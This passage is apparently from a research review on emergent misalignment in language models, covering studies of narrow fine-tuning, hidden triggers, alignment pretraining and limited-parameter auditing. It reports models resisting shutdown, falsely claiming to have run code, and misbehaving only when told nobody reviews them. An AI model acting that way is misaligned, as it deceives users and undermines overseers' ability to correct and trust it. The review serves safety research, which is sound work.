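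The comparison also gave little support to the idea that fine-tuning simply returns a model to its pretrained state. On 320 questions designed to test for harmful answers, all seven fine-tuned models scored significantly differently from the pretrained model. However, some of the difference may come from the format, because a pretrained model isn't trained to answer questions and the researchers had to rewrite the prompts for it.

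Zhang and colleagues then tried to predict how harmless the answers would be after the narrow fine-tuning from the network's activations before it. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it reads a prompt. For each test question, they measured how strongly the activations pointed in each of 150 directions, and they fitted a statistical model to these measurements. On questions left out of the fitting, the predictions accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation in harmlessness scores. Activations from the pretrained model and from the instruction-trained model both worked.

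So something in the model before fine-tuning partly determines which questions it will later answer badly. This need not be a hidden tendency to give bad answers, since the activations also encode what a question is about and what kind of answer it calls for. If the model learns recklessness from financial advice and extends it to similar questions, activations recorded beforehand would predict the result because they show which questions are similar. The 20 to 50 percent figure also describes differences between questions within one model, so it doesn't show whether one model is more prone to emergent misalignment than another.

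### Why a narrow lesson spreads

In principle, fine-tuning on risky financial advice could produce a model that is reckless only about finance. Zhang and colleagues looked for such a model by fine-tuning one of their Qwen models on the same data under several learning schedules, which set the size of each training step. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run that fitted the training data better was also better aligned.

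With 24 test questions, the largest such advantage was about 16 or 17 points out of 100. It shrank steadily with more questions, to about 4 points with 200 user questions and about 2 with the 320 harmfulness questions, so most of the apparent advantage was noise. In general, runs that had learned the financial advice better were more misaligned.

The search covered one model and one dataset, and a small calculation shows why changing the schedule might never find a narrow solution. Suppose a model's harmfulness on a question is the sum of contributions from a general signal of strength a, present in every question, and a finance signal of strength b, present only in questions about money. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights on these signals, u and v, from a starting value of 0. Harmfulness is then au + bv on financial questions and au on all others, and training pushes it to 1 on financial questions.

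Gradient descent changes u in proportion to a and v in proportion to b at every step, so any schedule of step sizes that reaches the target ends at u = a/(a² + b²) and v = b/(a² + b²). Harmfulness on other questions is then a²/(a² + b²). If a is 3 and b is 1, that is 0.9, so nearly all of the trained harmfulness carries over. If a is 1 and b is 3, it is 0.1. A strictly narrow solution, with u at 0 and v at 1/b, also fits the training data perfectly, but gradient descent never reaches it. When a is 3 and b is 1, the narrow solution also requires a change in the weights more than three times as long. This is one way a general solution can be easier to learn than a narrow one.

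Before fine-tuning, the models with a = 3 and a = 1 are both completely harmless, and afterward both have learned the financial advice perfectly. Fine-tuning creates their harmfulness, because the developer supplied the target, but how far it spreads depends on a and b, which were already there. Testing the models' answers before fine-tuning would have found no difference between them, so the difference in a and b is cryptic in the same sense as the hidden differences in the two-weight model.

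In real networks, the spread also seems to follow similarities that exist before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each test question's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, and then how each question's activations moved during fine-tuning. In a middle layer, the overlap accounted for about 84 percent of the variation in how closely a question's movement matched that of the training prompts, while overlap with random directions accounted for about 3 percent. In the last layer, the figures were 26 and 4 percent. A large change in activations does not by itself mean a harmful answer.

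### Were the bad answers there already?

In a simpler kind of release, fine-tuning would make a model's rare answers common. A measured rate of 0 percent before fine-tuning can't rule this out. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 400 tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.75 percent, and a far lower rate would matter in a model with millions of users.

Askin and colleagues have evidence against this version from experiments on subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from training data that seem unrelated to them. They made a teacher model misaligned by fine-tuning it on a narrow dataset. A student model, which started as a copy of the original aligned model, then wrote its own answers to harmless prompts. The teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote, and training pushed the student toward those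 probabilities.

For Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the students' average rate of misaligned answers rose from 6.7 percent to 67.2 percent, compared with 83.3 percent for the teachers. The researchers repeated this type of training with a filter that discarded the student's misaligned answers before they could affect the weights and kept 80 to 85 percent of all answers. The students became just as misaligned. If training had worked by reinforcing the student's own rare bad answers, the filter should have prevented the misalignment.

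The teacher's probabilities must therefore have carried the misalignment, even for harmless text. The student's starting weights may also have contributed. Since the two models began as copies, training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on one kind of text may make its weights, and so its behavior on other text, more like the teacher's. When the researchers replaced the prompts with mathematics problems, the rate reached only 24.5 percent, despite more than six times as many examples.

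### Has the safety training gone?

Fine-tuning that misaligns a model seems not to erase its safety training, since Askin and colleagues found that restoring alignment was much easier than teaching most of that training again would be. They built twelve datasets from three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), each with aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts. Fine-tuning on 4,100 misaligned examples from one dataset made a model broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning it on 4,100 aligned examples from almost any of the twelve then brought the rate of misaligned answers close to zero, even when the subject and task differed from those of the misaligned examples.

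It seems unlikely that 4,100 examples on a topic such as sports critiques could teach a model everything it needs to behave safely on other topics. More likely, much of what the model learned in safety training was still in its weights but no longer determined its answers. The character explanation would predict this, because it treats the helpful assistant as one of several characters the model can adopt. But a general rule such as "give good answers" may also be easier to learn than a narrow one, so the recovery doesn't favor the character explanation over the idea that models learn whichever rule is easier.

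The way misalignment spread is also hard to explain by the loss of safety training alone. Misalignment learned from one dataset carried over more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same subject. A model trained on bad medical advice was likely to give bad advice about sports too, and changing the task reduced the effect more than changing the subject did. If fine-tuning had only weakened the safety training, misalignment should have spread more evenly. Some unevenness would still be possible, since some safety lessons may be easier to lose than others.

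Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, tested models trained only on acceptable examples. One dataset taught the model to choose farm animals by sex, which is normal in breeding. The researchers then asked it about people, for example in hiring, where choosing by sex is discrimination. A second recommended keeping and sharing research data, and the test questions concerned app users' private data. A third described dangerous acts in factual settings, such as animals jumping from cliffs, and the test questions concerned people's physical safety.

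Across four open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, the rate of misaligned answers on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4 percent to 29.2–51.1 percent. On privacy, it rose from at most 2.4 percent to 11.9–31.2 percent. The increase on physical safety was smaller, and the two Llama models already gave misaligned answers to more than 20 percent of those questions. On the general questions used to detect emergent misalignment, no model gave misaligned answers more than 2 percent of the time.

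Erosion of safety training can't easily explain misalignment this local, because a model that had lost that training should have failed the general questions too. Adding aligned examples from the affected subject helped, but adding general safety examples didn't reliably help, even when they outnumbered the fine-tuning examples four to one. Nor do we need a malicious character to explain the misalignment, since the model learned behavior that was acceptable in its original setting and used it where it was wrong.

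Bakman and colleagues also found that the behavior spread to those questions in particular because the original models represented them much as they represented the training questions, and fine-tuning moved both in a similar direction. This resembles the calculation with a and b, where existing similarity determines how far a newly learned behavior spreads.

The study shows that acceptable data can have this effect, but it does not show how often it would. The researchers generated each training example together with a test question in which the same behavior would be harmful, so the two had similar wording and structure. Rewording the test questions lowered the rates but did not remove the effect. The researchers also found the effect with Dolly, an existing instruction dataset.

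These local failures are hard to reconcile with the broad misalignment that Zhang and colleagues got from upvoted chemistry answers. People wrote those answers for a forum, and readers may have upvoted some that would be unsafe from an assistant. The difference in results may also come from the models. Until someone tests both kinds of data on the same model, erosion may explain some of the misalignment, but it is a weak explanation for most of it.

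### Changing what the model learned in pretraining

If a character learned in pretraining causes emergent misalignment, changing the pretraining data should change the effect. Askin and colleagues could test this with little compute because they built an artificial language and trained small networks on it from scratch.

Each prompt in this language is a task label followed by a sequence of short strings that represent ideas. The domain determines which ideas can follow one another. Each task has two answers. In one task, for example, the answer is either the last idea in the sequence or the first. The researchers called one answer to each task aligned and the other misaligned, though neither is better. They pretrained a network on every combination of domain, task and answer, fine-tuned it to give the aligned answer everywhere, and then fine-tuned it for a few steps on misaligned answers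 to one task in one domain.

This reproduced the effect cleanly. In one case, the network's rate of misaligned answers on its fine-tuned task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains, even though one domain had almost nothing in common with the original. The effect on other tasks ranged from almost nothing to 78 points. Misalignment generally spread more strongly to other domains when the network had learned the task well before fine-tuning, though this comparison included only six tasks.

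To study the role of pretraining, Askin and colleagues trained four networks in which the misaligned version made up 32.5, 55, 77.5 or 100 percent of the pretraining answers. All four then had the same aligned fine-tuning and the same narrow misaligned fine-tuning. On the easiest task, the rate of misaligned answers outside the fine-tuned combination stayed between 15 and 18 percent whatever the pretraining mix. On the hardest task, it rose from about 7 to 15 percent as the misaligned share of pretraining answers increased, and its ratio to the rate on the fine-tuned combination rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

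By that ratio, the rate on the fine-tuned combination rose only from about 35 to 41 percent. So the extra pretraining on misaligned answers mainly affected how broadly the network generalized from fine-tuning, not how well it learned the fine-tuned behavior. That fits the idea that pretraining supplies something that fine-tuning then brings out.

Two things weaken this conclusion. First, the researchers describe their measure as the rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning, not the increase over the rate before it. A network that had seen only misaligned answers in pretraining may have kept some of them through the aligned fine-tuning, and the measure would count these as spread. Second, the experiment used one network for each mix, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of the trend. And because "misaligned" is only a label in this language, the result is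 not evidence about malicious characters.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran a comparable experiment in English. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on different data. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of invented documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned and served the AI's own interests, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any instruction or safety training.

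| Pretraining text | Questions matched to the added documents | Questions from a textbook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents with badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents with well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Text about well-behaved AI thus had a large effect, including on textbook questions that the invented documents had not drawn on. The evidence that text about bad AI makes a model worse is weaker. Random guessing would select the misaligned action half the time, so rates of 45 and 51 percent may reflect near-random choice rather than a tendency to misbehave.

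All four models then had identical instruction and safety training. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for later training to target. As with the four enzymes that Baier and colleagues evolved, the models' ranking before the later training didn't predict their ranking after it.

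Tice and colleagues also tried to use pretraining to reduce emergent misalignment in these models, and report that the attempt failed. If emergent misalignment brought out the dispositions that their questions measure, the model that chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time should have been less susceptible. The result counts against that version of the character explanation, but not against every version. The added documents changed the model's predictions about AI systems, but the model also learned from ordinary web text, including text by malicious people. Fine-tuning on bad advice may bring out a character like those writers.

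An earlier version of *Alignment Pretraining* appeared to support the erosion explanation. After safety training, the researchers fine-tuned the sibling models on about 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python questions. The ordinary model and the one trained on text about badly behaved AI returned to roughly their original levels of misalignment, while the other two stayed aligned. The pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with about a hundred times as much data and a slightly different mix, and they added a note that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". The later paper reports instead that the effects of pretraining survive this kind of fine-tuning.

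The effect of such documents may also be narrower than the first tests suggested. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. It trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

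On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models differed in the expected order, though by less than in the original study. In conversations, including the usual tests for emergent misalignment, the two models trained on documents about AI were mostly alike, and both did at least as well as the third. In one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. In tests where the models carried out tasks, the three had similar average scores. So the documents made a visible difference mainly on questions like those in the documents. Fine-tuning the models on harmful examples might have brought out a difference that these tests missed, but the researchers didn't do this.

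### Applying the Hsp90 standard

The best evidence in the Hsp90 dispute came from strains whose genetic differences researchers could identify and show existed before Hsp90 was impaired. To meet the same standard for emergent misalignment, researchers would need several sibling models that behave alike in ordinary tests. They would measure some hidden difference between the models, then fine-tune them all identically on narrow harmful data. If the earlier measurement predicted which models became most misaligned, fine-tuning would have released a difference that was already there.

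None of these experiments meets the whole standard. Tice and colleagues come closest, because they measured a difference between their siblings and looked at emergent misalignment as well as ordinary training. But the siblings differed visibly before fine-tuning, and there was only one of each kind. With four models, even a correlation of 0.9 between the earlier measurement and the later misalignment would not be statistically significant. Askin and colleagues gave their four networks identical harmful fine-tuning, but in an artificial language. Chang and colleagues compared siblings that differed by chance, but did not fine-tune them on harmful data.

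The test would also need a control: a second copy of each sibling, fine-tuned for just as long on good answers to the same narrow questions. If both copies became equally misaligned, erosion would be the likely cause. Researchers would have to test both copies on prompts that resemble the training data, because a model can seem aligned on general questions and still misbehave on these prompts.

Comparing siblings that differ only by chance still can't reveal a disposition that they all share. Testing for one would require a sibling without it, and the only known way to make such a sibling is to change its pretraining, which takes a lot of compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on a high-end processor, so ten would take about 200,000 hours.

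Testing whether chance differences matter would take much less computation, because Chang and colleagues' 75 pretrained models already exist. Askin and colleagues needed only 20 to 75 minutes on one processor to fine-tune a model at least seven times as large, so fine-tuning all 75 on the same bad advice should take less than 100 processor-hours. Models that small may give too many muddled answers for a judge to score well. Deciding what to measure before fine-tuning is harder, since a hidden difference may lie in how strongly a model would generalize a lesson it has not yet learned.

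## Can hidden dispositions be found before they surface?

A test shows only what a model does under the conditions tested. If a model answers a thousand ordinary questions well, its developer learns more about how it handles similar questions than about how it will handle prompts that look very different. Geneticists face the same limit with variants that seem silent, and they respond by changing the environment or the genetic background. AI researchers have begun to do something similar by varying prompts and training.

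### Clean on the standard questions

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can undo emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, using three random seeds. They asked each resulting model the eight usual questions for emergent misalignment, 100 times per question, and got almost no misaligned answers. On a test of truthfulness, where misaligned models tend to do worse, a retrained model did about as well as the original GPT-4o.

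The researchers then added an instruction before the same questions to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The instruction contains no request for harm, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with it. The retrained models gave about ten times as many misaligned answers with the instruction as without it, mostly on two of the eight questions.

A rate ten times as high is still only 0.41 percent, or roughly ten answers in 2,400. Even if all ten were to those two questions, the rate on them would be under 2 percent. The better evidence is that the pattern recurred in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, where it persisted after about 43,000 benign examples.

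The gap was much wider when insecure code and benign conversation were mixed in one dataset. When insecure code made up a fifth of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time with the coding instruction. Without the instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4 percent even when insecure code made up 90 percent.

Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, which appears only when the prompt has something in common with the bad training data. They suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its context-specific ones, and that benign examples reduce the general tendencies without fully erasing the context-specific ones. The original and retrained models behave alike on the usual questions but differ under the coding instruction, so the difference between them is hidden in the relevant sense, though it comes from the training data rather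 than from chance.

### Guessing the trigger

A developer who doesn't know that insecure code got into the training data would have little reason to test for misalignment with coding prompts, and some triggers are harder to guess. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. After training on a mix that included bad security advice, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers when the user asked for an explanation suitable for a complete beginner.

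Researchers have already missed a hidden disposition. The group that discovered emergent misalignment also trained models on insecure code that the user requested for teaching purposes, and found no broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues retested this with GPT-4.1, using questions framed as class material, and found that 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers, so the result depends on the model as well as the prompt.

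Wider testing doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and coworkers that used a realistic training pipeline. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in tests where the model carried out tasks.

A computer can try far more prompts than a person can. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) catalogs over 1,300 unexpected patterns of behavior that automated methods elicited from language models. For one of Alibaba's models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the search found prompts that made it claim to have run code when it had not. About a million attempts to make the same model lash out at the user in anger failed, as did about 920,000 attempts to make it recommend hard drugs. Such searches take a lot of computation, and even when one fails, a prompt it didn't try might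 still elicit the behavior.

### Training as a test

An auditor can also train the model slightly toward a suspected behavior instead of changing the prompt. A model that already has the disposition should need less training. For example, one of the two-weight models learned in 4 steps what took the other 13. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a procedure in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*.

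1. The auditor collects a few hundred examples in which an assistant blatantly shows the suspected behavior.
2. The auditor fine-tunes the model on them for 100 steps but updates only a random fraction p of the trainable weights. For larger models, these weights belong to an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while the model's own weights stay fixed.
3. Every ten steps, the model answers prompts that were not in the training set, and a second language model scores how strongly the answers show the behavior.
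4. The auditor repeats the training with all the trainable weights and divides the first final score by the second. Kane and colleagues call this ratio recovered elicitability. A ratio near 1 means that the partial training worked as well as the full training.
5. The auditor does the same with a control, which is either a similar model believed not to have the behavior or a different behavior that the model is believed not to have.

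The test depends on training the right share of the weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a behavior appears once an underlying tendency reaches 10. One model starts at 6 and a control starts at 0, so neither shows the behavior. Training all the weights for 100 steps raises the tendency by 50, and both models then show it. Each weight contributes a small part of that increase, so training only a tenth of them raises the tendency by about 5, which is enough for the first model to show the behavior but not the control.

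| Share of weights trained | Model with the hidden tendency | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 8.5, no behavior | 2.5, no behavior |
| 10% | 11, behavior appears | 5, no behavior |
| 25% | 18.5, behavior appears | 12.5, behavior appears |

The models look different only when the fraction of weights is between 8 and 20 percent, because neither model learns the behavior with fewer weights and both learn it with more. The auditor doesn't know the starting values, so the procedure has to try several fractions.

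In this simple picture, training a tenth of the weights for 100 steps has the same effect as training all of them for 10, so an auditor could train all the weights and stop early instead. Kane and colleagues found that the choice of fraction was critical, which suggests that this picture is incomplete. Training a small random set of weights may be enough to bring out behavior the network can already produce in some contexts, but not enough to teach it new behavior. They did not test this explanation.

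### Constructed models

Kane and colleagues first built five models from Qwen3-8B, each with one bad behavior. One ignored obvious dangers that the user mentioned, and another argued against shutting down AI systems. Each model misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody reviewed its answers. Each had a control model trained on the same prompts but always with the good answer.

When the researchers trained 5 percent of the weights, every model showed its own behavior more strongly than its control did. The gap was usually largest when they trained 3 to 10 percent. They also trained each of the five models on each of the five behaviors. At 5 percent, four models learned their own behavior almost as well as they did with full training, and didn't learn the others. The fifth model, which left long tasks unfinished, didn't learn its own behavior at that fraction. Neither did the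 other four, perhaps because it involves working through a list while the other behaviors involve ordinary prose. An auditor who tried only 5 percent would have wrongly cleared the fifth model.

Kane and colleagues report that ten other attempts to expose the behaviors did not distinguish the models from their controls. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because some of the attempts tested whether a model would talk about its behavior. They started the model's answer with words such as "Honestly, the real reason I do this is", and the judge looked for an admission or description of the behavior. Telling the models that nobody reviewed the answers would have made them misbehave directly, though an auditor wouldn't know to do this.

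The next test used AuditBench, a set of models that other researchers had built from Qwen3-14B to try out auditing methods. The training examples were related to each model's hidden behavior but did not show it directly. For example, those for a model skeptical of laws regulating AI dismissed safety checks and urged companies to release AI systems quickly. The procedure separated all seven models tested from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly with 10 to 20 percent of the adapter's weights.

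Those seven came from a pool of thirteen. Kane and colleagues kept a model only if it showed its behavior more than half the time on prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than Qwen3-14B did. They set this rule in advance, and it makes the experiment clean. But it excluded six models, including one that subtly favored Russian interests and one that subtly promoted itself, and an auditor would especially want to catch behavior that is faint even when triggered. The control model also lacked the extra training that the AuditBench models had received, so some of the difference could come from that training in general. Comparing the seven models with one another on the same examples would have checked for this.

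Hidden dispositions may be easier to find in constructed models than in natural ones for another reason. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's activations. They could identify the subject by comparing the model's activations on the first few tokens of unrelated text before and after fine-tuning. According to a summary of the work, *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, models made this way may not be realistic stand-ins for models with broader training. If their activations carry traces of the subject even on unrelated text, a little further training may bring the behavior out unusually easily.

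### Behavior that nobody planted

The caution doesn't apply to Kane and colleagues' last experiments, which used behavior that arose in ordinary development. Google's Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress after several rounds of conversation. The researchers trained it and two models of similar size without this tendency on examples of distressed answers. Gemma needed 15 to 25 percent of the adapter's weights to express as much distress as it did after full training. The other two did not get that far with 25 percent.

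They then compared different behaviors in the same model, including the one the WeirdChat search had found prompts for. The table shows the ratio at 5 percent and the smallest share of weights at which each control behavior appeared.

| Model | Behavior | Ratio at 5% | Control behavior first appears at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | Distress | 0.89 | |
| Gemma | Answering in Greek | 0.00 | 10% |
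| Gemma | Mentioning birds constantly | 0.00 | 15% |
| Qwen | Claiming to have run code | 0.64 | |
| Qwen | Lashing out in anger | 0.00 | 10% |
| Qwen | Recommending hard drugs | 0.00 | 15% |

The Qwen result is more convincing because the search gave an independent answer and Qwen scored at most 1 out of 100 on each of the three behaviors before training. The 95 percent interval for the 0.64 is 0.50 to 0.78, well above zero.

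Gemma's 0.89 is harder to interpret. Gemma already scored 15 for distress before training and 39 after full training, so even the original model would have had a ratio of 0.38. Counting only the rise from 15 gives about 0.83. The score during full training also peaked at 61 after 20 steps and then fell. The 5 percent run ended at 35, which would be a ratio of 0.57 against that peak. The contrast with Greek and birds holds under all of these calculations, but the exact number means little. It is also odd that 5 percent of the weights was nearly enough here, when Gemma needed 15 to 25 percent in the comparison with other models.

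The Qwen experiment included control behaviors but no control model. Safety training discourages a model from abusing users or recommending drugs, but it may do less to discourage false claims about running code. Some of the gap between 0.64 and 0.00 might therefore appear in any model with ordinary safety training, even one that never makes such claims. Testing a model without the tendency on the same three datasets would show whether it does.

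### What quick learning shows

Even with perfect controls, a model that learns a behavior quickly may not have shown it unaided before training. A model might learn to answer in rhyme within a few steps because it knows a lot of poetry, even if it had never rhymed without being asked. In the two-weight example, the faster learner gave a nearly correct answer before training. In a language model, the same speed could come from a tendency that some prompt would trigger, or just from having all the necessary skills.

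Limiting how many weights can change could also affect what the model learns. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on insecure code caused the most broad misalignment with adapters of intermediate size. It hypothesizes that a constrained model can become generally bad more easily than it can learn the narrow skill. If so, a limited-parameter test might create a bad character that wasn't there before. Training the five constructed models on one another's bad behaviors at 5 percent had little effect, which is some evidence against this. But limiting the weights may have a different effect in a small adapter than in a large one with most of its weights frozen.

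The value of a positive result depends on how often the test is wrong, which Kane and colleagues did not measure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 suspected behaviors are really present. If the test detects 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest, it would flag 40 real cases and 95 false ones, so only about 30 percent of its flags would be correct. An auditor could still use the test to decide where to search for triggers, but not as proof of a hidden disposition.

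The auditor also has to guess the behavior, though not the trigger. Guessing the behavior may be easier, because developers can list the behaviors they fear more readily than the contexts that might bring them out. The AuditBench results suggest that a rough guess can be enough, though it is unclear how rough. A positive result doesn't reveal the trigger, so it can't show how often, if ever, users would encounter the behavior. Kane and colleagues did not compare the procedure with other methods in a realistic audit, and they say their work does not show that it is reliable.

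### The biologist's versions

Trying new prompts is like raising organisms in new conditions. Fine-tuning a limited number of parameters is more like the mutation that weakened a signaling pathway and exposed a hidden difference between two worm strains with normal vulvas. Both the mutation and the fine-tuning have to be mild, because a mutation that destroyed the pathway would presumably ruin the vulva in both strains, just as training all the weights teaches the behavior to both models.

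But the fine-tuning is aimed at a result the researchers chose, and the mutation wasn't. In this respect the procedure is closer to Waddington's breeding of flies with altered veins, if he had bred two stocks for the same trait and compared how fast each responded. A fast response would suggest that the stock already carried suitable alleles, but he would learn nothing about traits he hadn't selected for.

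Crossing an organism into a new genetic background can change traits that nobody was looking for. The closest equivalent in neural networks is to fine-tune a model on an unrelated task and then test it broadly. Lu and colleagues did this, in effect, when they trained two branches of one model on arithmetic and one lost far more of its refusals than the other. An auditor who did this deliberately wouldn't have to guess the behavior before training, but would need tests broad enough to detect it afterward. Minder and colleagues' comparison of activations also works without a guess, provided the developer has kept a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning.

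### Retraining and the clean result

If a developer retrains a misaligned model on good examples, a clean test result afterward is weak evidence that the problem has gone. The retraining may have removed the behavior only in contexts like those of the good examples, which are often the contexts that standard tests cover. The developer should repeat the tests with prompts that resemble the data that caused the misalignment, which requires knowing what that data was. If the developer has a copy of the model from before it was trained on that data, going back to that copy seems safer than correcting the damaged one.

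Limited-parameter fine-tuning might help here too. A developer could train small fractions of the parameters in the retrained model and the earlier copy on the same bad examples, then compare the results. Kane and colleagues didn't test any models that had been misaligned and then corrected, so it isn't known whether the method would detect any misalignment that remains after correction.

### One checkpoint

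A clean result is also weak evidence about the recipe that produced the model. Dubiński and colleagues studied inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes bad examples seem appropriate, so that the model is less likely to misbehave when the instruction is absent. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 ten times on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, changing only the random seed. The added instruction told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying.

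In nine of the ten runs, the model rarely or never called itself Hitler when the instruction was absent. In the tenth, the method failed. Someone who had trained only one model would probably have concluded that the method works, but could have concluded the opposite. The nine successful models also differed from one another. Given the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90 percent of the time. These runs resemble individuals with hidden genetic differences more closely than anything else in the study, because they had the same data and differed only by chance.

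Abilities can vary in the same way. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that performance on some tasks splits into two groups across seeds. An average is misleading for such results, since no run scores near the average of 45 if half score 0 and half score 90. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. It confirmed that some abilities appear suddenly and at random during training, as a network learns which earlier parts of the text to use. Larger models are more likely to acquire these abilities. Both studies measured what models can do, and a disposition to misbehave need not follow the same pattern.

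A developer can learn more about a training recipe by testing several runs than by testing one, but can still miss a rare disposition, as the maze agents showed. Testing other runs also doesn't show that a particular model is free of hidden dispositions, since even a rerun with the same seed can fail on different prompts, as Chang and colleagues found. The developer therefore has to test the weights it intends to release, and test them again after any further fine-tuning.
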